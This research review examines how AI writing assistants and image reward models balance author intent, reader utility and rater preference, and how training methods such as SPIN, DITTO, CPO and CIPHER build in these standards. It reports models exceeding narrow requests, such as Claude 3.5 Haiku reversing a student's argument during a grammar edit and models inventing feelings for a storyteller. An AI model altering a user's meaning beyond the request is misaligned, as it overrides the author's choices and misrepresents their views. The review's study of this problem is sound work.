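A text can help one reader and hinder another. In *Know Your Audience* (2024), simpler summaries of science improved understanding mainly among readers who knew little about the topic. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers favoured a model's simplified versions for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments, but replacing a term like "NP-hard" with an everyday phrase makes the text less precise for a specialist. Which summary is more useful can also depend on how much the reader relies on it. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), annotators found human summaries more informative and faithful than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but less coherent, so someone who only wants the gist might reasonably choose a model's summary.

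If a developer can produce only one version, it has to decide how much each reader counts:

total utility = Σ wᵢ × utility for reader i

Outcome data can supply the utilities but not the weights wᵢ. Counting everyone equally would favour the largest group, even if a smaller group had far more at stake.

Results also depend on when they are measured. A tutor that gives students the answer improves their homework today but may lower their exam scores next month. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) similarly warns that the style a student prefers may not be the one that best helps them learn.

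Some readers don't seem to care about accuracy. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 16% of users give no weight to judged accuracy when choosing between two answers. They may not notice the errors, or may be asking about things where errors matter little. A harder case is a reader who wants to be misled. Suppose a man has lost most of his savings on a company's shares and asks for an article that will convince him they are sure to recover. He would prefer a confident falsehood to an honest assessment, but the honest article is better by the standard of reader utility because the falsehood would leave him less able to decide whether to sell.

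Critics could call this paternalistic. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that optimising for helpfulness alone could have an "eat your veggies" effect, but suggest that a model can still adapt helpful answers to the user's taste. Their experiment avoided the problem because it measured whether users answered questions quickly and correctly, which is what the users wanted to do. In general, a developer can let readers choose their own goals and use outcomes only to judge how well a text serves those goals. For example, a patient who would rather not know her survival odds can have a leaflet that omits them but says nothing false. The man with the shares is different because his goal is the false belief itself, and serving that goal means giving up the aim of leaving him better able to understand or decide.

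The standard also works poorly for writing meant to comfort or entertain. A condolence letter rarely helps anyone make a decision, and the natural way to find out whether it consoled its reader is to ask, which relies on the opinions that outcome tests were meant to replace.

Finally, an author may have no duty to help the reader. The fan of Emma Blackery didn't owe strangers a clearer account of her music. The tenant with the broken fridge writes to demand a repair, but would privately settle for $50 off the rent. Knowing this would make the landlord much better able to act, so a model that maximised reader utility would include it in the letter, and the tenant would be right to be furious. A medicine's manufacturer, by contrast, might want its leaflet to play down a side effect, but it owes patients the information, so their understanding should count against its wishes. An experiment could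 measure how much an extra sentence helps the landlord or the patient, but whether the author has a duty to include it depends on the relationship between author and reader.

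## When the author is the one giving instructions

The tenant with the broken fridge might ask a model to polish his letter to the landlord. He is then both the author and the user, so a model that changes what he meant also fails to do what its user asked, even if raters would prefer the changed letter or the landlord would find it more useful.

### Essays about money and happiness

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, paid 100 people in the United States $8 each to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They picked 45 at random to write alone and gave the other 55 a chat window with GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 said the model had generated less than 40% of their text, and the chat logs were consistent with this. These light users mostly looked up arguments or asked for criticism of a draft. The other 27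 were heavy users.

Heavy users found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than people who had written alone did. Judging by the published test statistics, the gap was about half a standard deviation for creativity and about 1.4 standard deviations for voice. Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays and struggled about equally to write them. A study of this size could miss a modest difference in satisfaction, but is unlikely to miss one as large as the difference in voice.

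GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people writing alone. This increase is relative, so if 40% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 68% of the heavy users' would have been. Abdulhai and colleagues take this to mean that heavy users' essays didn't convey the writers' actual opinions.

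The experiment can't confirm that, because the questionnaire before the task asked about writing habits and attitudes to AI but not opinions about money. A heavy user who handed in a neutral essay may never have had a firm view. Heavy users also chose to rely on the model, and people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to do so.

That tendency would have to be strong to explain the whole result. Take the 40% again, and suppose that the model changed nobody's stance. For 68% of heavy users to be neutral, undecided people would have to be about three times as likely as decided people to become heavy users:

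(0.68 / 0.32) / (0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 3.2

So the model probably made some essays more neutral, though the effect may be smaller than the headline figure. Comparing all 55 people who had the model with all 45 who didn't would be a better test, because chance alone determined who had it.

### Edits for grammar

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether people can avoid these effects by writing the whole essay first and asking only for corrections. They used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised the draft. The researchers gave the original drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with one of five instructions, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

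The students mostly made small changes in many different directions, while the models made larger changes in much the same direction. When told simply to revise the essay, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, while the students' use of any part of speech typically changed by less than 5%. One student had compared self-driving cars to something out of *Back to the Future*. When told to expand on the draft, Gemini removed the reference to the film and wrote about "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement".

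Another student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". When told to revise for grammar, Claude 3.5 Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. It also reversed the student's reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The new sentence gives an argument for the cars as a reason to wait, which nobody asking for a grammar check would want.

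Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models alter meaning even when told to make minimal edits or to fix only the grammar. But the instruction they call "minimal" reads "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", so rewriting the essays was the expected response. The grammar instruction did ask for grammar fixes, but in the main test it came with the expert's comments, some of which asked for changes to the content, so a model that acted on them was arguably following the rest of its prompt.

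The grammar edits changed the essays much less without the comments. On one measure, GPT-5 mini's grammar edits changed the essays by 0.013 without comments and 0.042 with them. On another, its grammar edits without comments changed the essays about a fifth as much as its "minimal" rewrites did (0.051 against 0.240). A plain request for grammar fixes is therefore much safer than the paper's summary suggests, although an occasional edit could still be as bad as the one about the perks and cons, even if the average change is small.

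### What a distance between two texts can establish

These measures rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a program computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar lists. For two lists a and b, researchers usually calculate

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Abdulhai and colleagues plotted the essays' embeddings on a two-dimensional map and looked at how far, and which way, each revision moved them.

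Van Nuenen (2026) used one of the same embedding programs in *Voice Under Revision* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcribed oral histories. The average similarity between a story and its rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model, compared with 0.22 for two random texts. He took this as confirmation that the models had changed the stories' style but not their content.

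Both results can be true because the researchers used different baselines. A rewrite can be much closer to the original than a stranger's story is, yet further from it than the author's own revision would have been. No particular degree of similarity marks the point where the meaning changes.

Embeddings also measure small but important changes poorly. Swapping "perks" and "cons" reverses an argument, but it may move the embedding much less than replacing every casual phrase with a formal one, which needn't change any claim. The models' revisions moved in the same direction, which is good evidence of a systematic change, but that change could be mostly in tone.

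One of van Nuenen's examples suggests that content changed too. The storyteller, who loved keeping people happy, messaged a stranger in an online group who had changed their name to "disgusting trash". Claude, told to preserve the author's voice, gave the storyteller a "deep, almost instinctive need" to see others doing okay. It also described the happiness that followed as "Not proud, not accomplished", a distinction the storyteller hadn't made. These are new claims about a real person's feelings, and a high similarity score doesn't show that they are true.

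A model acting as judge can read an essay's conclusion, so it has a better chance of catching a reversed argument. But its verdict depends on how much qualification it allows before calling an essay neutral. One person who wrote without a model argued that money brings happiness when it pays for food, safety or medicine, but not when people use it to soothe their insecurities. A judge could reasonably call that a qualified yes or a neutral answer. If models tend to add qualifications, some of the extra neutral essays may express the same opinion more carefully.

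Neither tool measures whether the author would mind a change. To find out, a researcher could ask writers for their main claim before they start, then show them each of the model's changes and ask whether they want it. The 86 students and 300 storytellers weren't asked, because both studies used existing collections.

### Keeping a personal voice

Van Nuenen's evidence about style is stronger. He measured 13 features, such as word length and the share of function words ("the", "of", "and"). When he asked the three models to improve a story while keeping its meaning, each feature moved in the same direction in all three. On average, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while commas rose by 67%. The share of stories containing at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

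Asking the models to "rewrite" a story instead of "improve" it made little difference. Asking them to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average change by 32%, from 1.11 standard deviations to 0.76. This instruction limited additions more than removals, roughly halving the increase in emotional words but reducing the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10% to 15%.

Many of the changes are tiny. Asked to improve someone's story about a break-up, GPT-5.4 changed "I can't stop crying" to "I cannot stop crying" and split a long, breathless sentence about the end of the relationship into tidy ones. The facts stay the same, but the person sounds calmer. Van Nuenen points out that it is unclear which of these changes a human reader would notice.

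Writers can try to restore their own style by editing a model's draft. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 81 people doing writing tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. Participants did some tasks alone. For others, they listed the details to include, received a draft of about 150 words from OpenAI's o4-mini, and spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

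Their edits were often idiosyncratic. One person changed "cozy" to "comfortable", another cut "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man", and a third added language from a traditional Church of England eulogy.

Baumler and colleagues compared styles with a different kind of embedding, trained to recognise texts by the same author. The edits moved the drafts towards each writer's own style, not just towards human writing in general. But the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to the writer's, and resembled one another more than the unaided texts did.

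The writers didn't perceive this gap. They rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as the ones they had written alone. For future writing of this kind, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a model's draft, 20 would write alone, and three would use the draft unedited.

Writers' ratings and the style measure correlated only weakly (0.24), and either could be inaccurate. The writers may have removed well-known signs of AI, such as dashes, and overlooked the rest. The measure may have picked up habits that the writers don't consider part of their style. It also had to compare texts from different tasks, so it could have penalised writers whose style varies between, for example, wedding vows and apologies.

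Someone who knows the writer well might be a better judge than either. A bride could think her vows sound like her, for example, and her husband could disagree. The study included no such judges, and couldn't easily have done so, because the writers had made up the details and would never send the texts.

### Three measures of the author's side

The two experiments with live writers produced different combinations of satisfaction, sense of voice and faithfulness to the original aim:

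| | Heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues | Editors in Baumler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | About the same as writing alone | Most would choose to work this way again |
| Sense of voice | Much weaker than writing alone | As strong as writing alone |
| Original aim | Unknown, but more essays were neutral | Writers supplied the details and reported correcting facts in about 31% of texts |

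The difference in voice is easy to explain. The writers in Baumler and colleagues' study had instructions to make the text sound like themselves, and had chosen tasks where this mattered to them. The heavy users of GPT-4o mini, by contrast, were writing a short essay for researchers they would never meet.

For such an essay, the author's satisfaction is a reasonable standard. It reflects everything the author gains and loses, including the time and effort saved, and people may gladly give up some of their voice in exchange. A developer who insisted that they should mind this loss would be substituting its own preference for theirs.

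A writer's satisfaction with an edit depends only on the changes she notices. Suppose a model makes 20 changes to an essay, and its author would reject six of them if she considered each one. If she notices and undoes three of the six, the essay she is happy with still contains three unwanted changes. Training a model to maximise her satisfaction would not discourage unwanted changes that are hard to spot.

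A writer's judgment about voice is harder to overrule, since nobody else can say whether a text feels like the writer's own. But voice isn't always important. The tenant may not care whether his letter sounds like him, as long as it still includes his demand for a repair.

The author's original aim should count most when the request is narrow. A student who asks for a grammar check has decided what she wants to say, and changing her conclusion would go beyond her request, even if the new one were better. If she asks for help with the argument, her conclusion is open to discussion too.

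Abdulhai and colleagues propose, as a general standard, that a model should produce text like what its user would have written with enough time and effort. The standard works well for a busy writer who knows what she thinks, but less well for someone writing in a second language, who may want prose she couldn't produce alone with any amount of effort. The standard also allows the writer's opinion to change, because people change their minds as they write. The 86 students received an expert's comments before they wrote their second drafts, and it would be unreasonable to call every resulting change a distortion.

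A change to an author's view is an improvement by her own standards if she would still choose it after seeing what changed and why. The student who accepts "likely" in place of "inevitable" has made the new claim her own if she compared the two words and decided she couldn't defend the stronger one. If she skimmed a fluent paragraph and pressed "accept", she approved the paragraph but may not have agreed to the weaker claim.

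One light user in the money experiment falls somewhere in between. This person gave the model a draft and asked how to improve its "clarity of thought". The model suggested a new opening, which said that understanding money and happiness "may depend on various factors in an individual's life". The writer evidently saw this sentence and chose to keep it, since they put it into the essay almost unchanged and asked the model whether the result was "good to go". The original draft had also said that the answer might depend on other things, so the new opening changed the wording more than the opinion.

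Developers could test for endorsement directly by showing a group of writers both the original claim and the model's version, with the original as the default for a random half and the model's version as the default for the rest. If most writers keep whichever version is the default, their acceptance of the model's claim is weak evidence that they prefer it. If most choose the model's claim regardless of the default, and can explain it in their own words a few days later, the model has probably helped them reach a view they hold.

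### Pictures that should look rough

A writer can easily miss a lost "perhaps", but someone who asks for a dim, blurry picture of a street and gets a crisp, sunny one will notice at once. Developers often train image generators with reward models, as they do language models. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how those reward models handle such requests.

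The researchers took 300 ordinary descriptions of scenes and had a language model add several qualities that people usually consider faults, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Image generators made one picture from each version. Each reward model then scored both pictures against the altered description, and the researchers checked which picture scored higher. Another AI model judged which picture followed the altered description better, and its judgements agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.80).

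| Model | What it learned from | Scored the requested picture higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | Images and their captions | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | Images and their captions | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Choices by people who wrote the prompts | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Annotators' choices | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Annotators' choices | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Annotators' choices | 38.1% |

HPSv3 did worse than chance. In one case it scored the ordinary picture 11.56 and the one that matched the request 0.17. BLIP and CLIP, which were trained only to match images with text and not on preferences, did best, so the requests were not too hard to understand.

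The likely explanation is that a reward model's score combines two things:

score = fit to the request + general appeal

Most people who ask for a picture want an attractive one, so in most training examples a reward model can predict the raters' choices quite well by learning what people tend to like. But it treats fit to the request as one more quality to add to the score, so enough polish can outweigh an explicit request for a rough picture. Suppose the rough picture scores 2 points higher on fit to the request, but the polished one scores 3 points higher on general appeal. The polished picture then scores 1 point higher overall, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a predicted σ(1) ≈ 73% chance of being preferred.

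HPSv3's developers probably strengthened the general taste by the way they collected their data. According to Guo, Qian and colleagues, annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to take part, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' shared verdict exceeded 95%. These filters remove careless labels, but they also remove the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

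The same bias affected the scoring of emotions. The researchers made a picture of a happy person, then edited the expression while keeping everything else as similar as possible. When the request was for anger, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score only 19% of the time, while BLIP did so 96% of the time.

Guo, Qian and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs to address the objection that generated pictures with "bad" qualities are simply bad pictures. They chose 2,928 photographs from photography sites whose blur, grain or strange exposure looked deliberate. A language model described the content and style of each photograph, and an image generator made a clean picture from the content description alone. Even when the request included the style, HPSv3 scored the clean pictures an average of 5.90 points higher than the originals, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15.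 For photographs that imitate degraded film, the gap was 13.2 points.

The photographers didn't write those requests, and the researchers inferred from where the photographs had appeared that the effects were intentional. The test is good evidence that HPSv3 undervalues a style the request describes, but it doesn't measure what the photographers wanted. HPSv3 also gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while attractive AI pictures often get 10 to 15.

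A reward model's preferences can carry over to a generator trained on its scores. DanceFlux was trained partly on scores from HPSv2.1, and about 64% of the time the picture it made for an altered request matched that request no better than the ordinary picture did. It could produce happy faces but often failed at angry or sad ones. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste instead of a general one, followed the requests best among the related models.

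An image generator can sensibly make attractive pictures when nobody has asked for anything else. Guo, Qian and colleagues accept this default but object when it overrides an explicit request. Google's Nano Banana followed the unusual requests well and also makes polished pictures, so developers don't have to choose between the two.

The researchers also worry about "reversed alignment", in which people adapt to what the model tends to produce. Someone who keeps getting sunny streets may eventually stop asking for gloomy ones. A developer who then surveys its users will find them satisfied, much as a writer can be satisfied with an essay because she hasn't noticed how it was changed.

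### Letting the person who asked choose

An obvious remedy is to collect preferences from the people who made the requests. Pick-a-Pic, a 2023 dataset, did this through a website where people typed their own prompts and chose the one they preferred of two pictures. PickScore, which was trained on these choices, favoured the requested picture 85% of the time, against 38% for HPSv3, as we would expect if requesters care more than strangers do about getting what they asked for.

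However, the two reward models also differ in size, design and age, and PickScore has its own biases. *Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used several reward models to train programs that fill in missing parts of pictures. Training on PickScore's scores led to dim lighting, few details and muted colours, while training on HPSv2's led to bright lighting, rich detail and vivid colours. Some of the requests for rough pictures asked for the kind of dimness that PickScore rewards, so it may have passed the test partly by luck.

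PickScore did worse than CLIP, which was not trained on preferences. People who request pictures usually want attractive ones too. A reward model trained on their pooled choices across half a million images will learn what most of them like, but someone with an unusual request is in the minority even among requesters.

Some evidence suggests that the damage is smaller, though. Guo, Qian and colleagues compared a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore with the version it started from. The training made its pictures more conventionally attractive, but did not significantly reduce how often it followed the unusual requests. A cleaner experiment would ask both hired raters and the person who wrote the prompt to choose between the same two pictures, and would include enough requests for ugly pictures to show where their choices differ.

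### What developers tell their models

Developers also try to protect authors through written rules. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a new subsection, "consider context carefully", which according to Newsroom America explains how models should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people intend and prefer. For an editing model, this could mean keeping the contractions of a writer who always uses them.

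Two of the Spec's other values also apply to editing. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which counts against changing a writer's conclusion without telling them. Care includes following the norms of the relevant profession, and Abdulhai and colleagues note that human copy-editors normally make small, targeted changes that preserve the author's voice.

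Applying these general principles to a particular paragraph takes judgment, as OpenAI intends. The company explains in its announcement that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company has also dropped most of its rules on style.

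The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the example of someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay. That person probably doesn't want radical changes, so a model that altered the content would be interpreting the request too liberally. By this standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku's earlier revision of the sentence about perks and cons clearly failed.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz compares OpenAI's new rules with the old ones and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. A more useful example would be a student who writes "Make this sentence better" above a claim that a war was inevitable. She has asked for more than a grammar check, but not for a different opinion. A model could improve the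 sentence, keep "inevitable", and tell her separately that "likely" would be easier to defend.

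## Which standard each training method builds in

A developer can write a rule that protects the student's word "inevitable", but a model's habits come largely from training. Every training method includes a standard for which text should become more probable. A developer who has her sentence, a model's rewrite and the version she hands in could train a model towards what she wrote, what raters like or what her teacher understands.

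### Copying the reference

Imitation training always treats the human text as the correct answer, because it doesn't compare that text with any alternative. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, point out that the imitation loss is lowest when the model's answers have the same distribution as those in the training data. If three in ten TL;DRs in that data are careless, a model that imitates them perfectly will also write careless ones three times in ten.

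Training a model to imitate reference texts assumes that whoever wrote them got them right. Even if they did, imitation serves author intent only if that writer is also the author whose intent matters. A model that learns from the summaries in NEJM Journal Watch copies the judgment of the experts who wrote them, not that of the researchers who wrote the original papers.

*InPars+* (2025), a paper on generating search queries, points out that imitation can't make a model better than its references or teach it to reject their errors. Developers have responded to these limits in opposite ways.

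### Ranking the human text above the model's

Chen and colleagues' method, SPIN, starts with a model that has already learned by imitation. The model answers each prompt in the collection, and training then makes the collection's answer more probable relative to the model's own. The improved model writes new answers, and the process repeats. For a collection answer y and a model answer y′, the loss is

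loss = −log σ(λ log [p(y | x) / pₜ(y | x)] − λ log [p(y′ | x) / pₜ(y′ | x)])

where p is the model in training, pₜ is the model at the start of the round, and a smaller λ allows bigger changes. Each fraction measures how much more probable a text has become during the round. The loss falls when y gains more than y′. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry loss for raters' choices, but nobody has compared the two texts. The collection's answer wins automatically.

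In one of the paper's examples, the first model was asked how commuters in Southampton travel and gave precise percentages that it had probably made up. The collection's answer was that it had no current data, but that buses had historically been the most popular. After one round, the model stopped giving percentages.

Chen and colleagues describe the answers used in SPIN as human, but the collection they came from, Ultrachat200k, consists of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models. One answer includes "I don't have access to current data", which would be an odd thing for a person to write. SPIN raised the average score on a set of standard tests from 58.14 to 63.16. This is good evidence that a model can learn more from a collection than it would by imitation alone, but it isn't evidence about human authors.

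With real authors, SPIN could make a model worse. Chen and colleagues show that under ideal conditions each round produces

pₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ pₜ(y | x) × [p_data(y | x) / pₜ(y | x)]^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of answers in the collection. Suppose that 30% of posters' summaries are careless but only 10% of the model's are. With λ = 2, the model's share of careless summaries rises to 18% after one round and 23% after two, and goes on rising towards 30%. SPIN therefore has the same destination as imitation, and Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed set of human texts puts a ceiling on what it can achieve.

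DITTO, from Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, applies a similar idea to one person at a time. It needs fewer than ten examples of that person's writing. The model first imitates them briefly, then generates its own versions at several stages of training. DITTO ranks all the texts as

author's texts ≥ latest model's ≥ earlier models' ≥ first model's

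and trains on pairs from this ranking. In 70% of the pairs the author's text beats one from the latest model, in 20% it beats one from an earlier model, and in 10% a later model's text beats an earlier one's. The loss has the same form as SPIN's, except that the comparison model in the fractions stays fixed. Updating it each round, as SPIN does, cut DITTO's win rate from 70.1% to 45.8% in one test, probably because the model fitted itself too closely to a handful of examples.

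Shaikh and colleagues explicitly assume that a person's way of writing scores highest, on average, by that person's own standard of quality. The assumption is about the person's writing on average, but each training pair applies it to a particular text, which the person may have written in a hurry.

They tested DITTO on 20 authors, ten of e-mails and blog posts and ten of news articles, with seven texts from each for training. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs sounded more like something the author had really written. In a separate study, 16 people, many of them PhD students, wrote four e-mails each, with GPT-4's drafts available as a starting point. They then compared outputs for two new e-mails without knowing which method had produced them. The win rates against the other methods were:

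| Method | E-mails and blogs (GPT-4 judging) | News (GPT-4 judging) | New e-mails (the 16 writers judging) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 with the author's texts in the prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Imitation | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

The results behind these averages varied by author. DITTO was the best method for nine of the ten news authors, with win rates from 72% to 93%, but for only five of the ten e-mail and blog authors. For three of the other five, GPT-4 with the author's texts in its prompt did better than DITTO. For another, plain imitation won 86% of its comparisons, while DITTO won 79%.

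The last column is the most useful for author intent, because the writers themselves were the judges. But they compared machine outputs only with other machine outputs, never an e-mail they had written with DITTO's version of it, so the assumption that they would prefer their own is untested.

Shaikh and colleagues also had one person write four e-mails and make 500 comparisons between a model's outputs. Training on the comparisons gave worse results than using DITTO with the four e-mails. The outputs were unlike anything the person would have written, so choosing the better of two revealed little about what they wanted. Preference learning with few judgments generally has this weakness, whether the judge is an author or a rater.

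### Letting the reference lose

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, started from the opposite suspicion, that human references are often worse than a good model's output. They wanted to improve ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. For each sentence they collected three translations, one from ALMA, one from GPT-4 and the human reference. Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored each translation by comparing it with the source sentence. The translation with the highest average score became the winner w, the one with the lowest became the loser l, and the researchers discarded the third. The loss is

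loss = −log σ(β log π(w | x) − β log π(l | x)) − log π(w | x)

The first term moves probability from the loser to the winner, and the second trains the model to imitate the winner. Both are necessary. For translations out of English, ALMA's average KIWI-XXL score was 82.7. Training only on imitation gave 82.4, while the full method gave 85.7, higher than GPT-4 and the human references. Losers were most useful when they were nearly right. With losers made by deleting and swapping words in good translations, the score was only 83.1.

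Xu and colleagues used the same metrics to choose the preferred translations and to measure the improvement, so they also had four bilingual speakers rate translations of 400 Chinese sentences by the old and new versions of ALMA. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6, so the gains weren't confined to the metrics.

The hidden assumption is that the metric has access to everything that matters about a translation. Xu and colleagues' own data, which came from the FLORES collection, cast doubt on this. In an earlier release of FLORES, described in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (Goyal, Gao and colleagues, 2021), every sentence came from English-language news, children's books or travel guides, and paid professionals translated it into other languages. Xu and colleagues' 2,009 sentences match the combined size of two parts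 of that release, so when their models translated from Chinese into English, the "reference" was almost certainly the author's original sentence and the Chinese "source" was a translation of it.

The share of outputs that scored higher than the reference, according to the two metrics, was:

| Direction | What the reference is | ALMA | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into English | The author's original sentence | 60% and 73% | 54% and 79% |
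| Out of English | A professional translation | 35% and 42% | 38% and 49% |

Authors' original sentences lost more often than the professionals' translations did. One likely reason is that a machine translation follows the Chinese closely, while the author never saw it. Anything the translator added, left out or misunderstood counts against the author.

Xu and colleagues' leading example of a flawed reference seems to be a case of this. The English reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years." They fault it for not spelling out CEP, Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, and prefer GPT-4's version, in which Martelly has been selected for the council for the fifth time. But Michel Martelly was Haiti's president. According to CEPR's *a look at the new provisional electoral council*, the country had formed one council after another since he took office in 2011, and DW, the German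 broadcaster, reported that a nine-member council was sworn in while he was ruling by decree. The author evidently meant the fifth council of his presidency. The Chinese translator took the sentence to mean that Martelly had joined the council five times, and both models faithfully translated the mistake.

A bilingual rater comparing the English with the Chinese would probably have agreed with Xu and colleagues. An English reader would come away with a false belief about Haitian politics. Rater preference here conflicts with both author intent and reader utility, because the judge relies on a faulty copy of what the author wrote.

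### Opposite lessons from the same pair

The Emma Blackery fan's TL;DR was "Emma music gud yes very love magic", whereas a model might write "Emma Blackery's music nearly makes me cry, and I love it." SPIN and DITTO would make the fan's line more probable and the model's line less probable. Xu and colleagues' method, with a metric that rewards clear summaries, would do the reverse. A developer can't tell which is right from the two lines alone, and also needs to know why the fan wrote that line, what the summary is for and what the metric can detect.

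Ranking the human text first makes sense when the output is meant to sound like a particular person who chose the examples with care, such as the e-mail writers in DITTO's study or someone who wants help with wedding vows. It makes little sense for old TL;DRs by strangers, many of whom spent only a few seconds thinking about them.

Allowing the judge to rank another text above the human one makes sense when the human text is only one attempt at a job that others could do as well, and the judge can check the result against the right source. Translating a travel guide out of English meets these conditions fairly well, since the metric checks the translation against the author's own sentence, but translating "back" into English does not.

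*Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) compared scientific abstracts before and after models edited them. The weakest abstracts improved to about average, while the best gained little and became somewhat less coherent. Part of this may be a statistical artefact, because texts picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to average the next time. But the results suggest that, within one collection, the human version may need to be marked as preferred where it was good and as rejected where it was poor.

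A developer who can reach the authors can ask which text they prefer. If the fan sees both lines and picks one, either loss can use that choice, with the author's preferred text as the winner.

### Learning from an author's edits

When someone edits a model's draft, they supply two texts and an implied judgment without any extra work. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, built a method called CIPHER on this. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as "informal, no closing". For the next task, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier tasks, merges the descriptions attached to them and adds the result to the prompt. The model itself doesn't change, and users can read and correct what it has inferred about them. The aim is to minimise

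total cost = Σ edit distance(draftₜ, edited versionₜ)

where edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of words or word pieces that turns one text into the other.

In tests where GPT-4 played the user, CIPHER reduced the amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for e-mails. Three people also edited some of the outputs, but they followed preferences that the researchers had assigned. The experiment shows that CIPHER can recover a preference that somebody applies consistently, but real authors may be less consistent.

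Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that an edit can serve as three different kinds of training data. With y for the draft and y′ for the edited version, a developer can:

- imitate the edited version, by maximising log π(y′ | x)
- treat the edit as a choice of y′ over y, and use the preference loss
- treat the edit distance between y and y′ as a cost, and train the model to write drafts with a low predicted cost

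Training a model to imitate the edited version assumes that version is good. A preference loss assumes only that it is better than the draft, which is a safer assumption if the author stopped editing halfway. Penalizing the model by the amount of editing assumes that this amount reflects how bad the draft was.

Misra and colleagues tried the first two with simulated users. A thorough user corrected everything that violated their preferences, and a partial user corrected only some of it. The figures are edits per word of the model's draft, so lower is better:

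| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | E-mails, thorough edits | E-mails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitation worked well when the edits were thorough but hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. The preference loss worked better for e-mails, but with thorough edits it produced worse summaries than no training did. Combining the losses produced by far the best summaries, but not the best e-mails.

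All three depend on authors changing what they dislike and accepting the rest. But writers don't notice every change, so if a student overlooks that the model dropped a "perhaps", her edited version counts as approval of the stronger claim. Adding a single "not" can also reverse an argument while barely changing the edit distance or the embedding.

The draft also influences the author. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, argue for learning from texts that people write independently. In their method, PROSE, a model attempts the person's writing task, compares its attempt with the person's text, revises its description of the person's preferences and tries again. It then drops any preference that the person's other texts don't support. PROSE did 33% better than CIPHER, again with a language model as the user.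 The paper also reports only a weak correlation (−0.43) between edit distance and how accurately a model had inferred a user's preferences.

Some edits don't show what an author will want in future tasks. If she changes Tuesday to Thursday in an invitation, she probably doesn't prefer Thursdays in general. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a system that helps organise events by e-mail, therefore learns from edits to format and style but ignores edits to content such as dates. This helps the system match how an author writes, but it also discards the edits in which she corrects a misstatement of her meaning.

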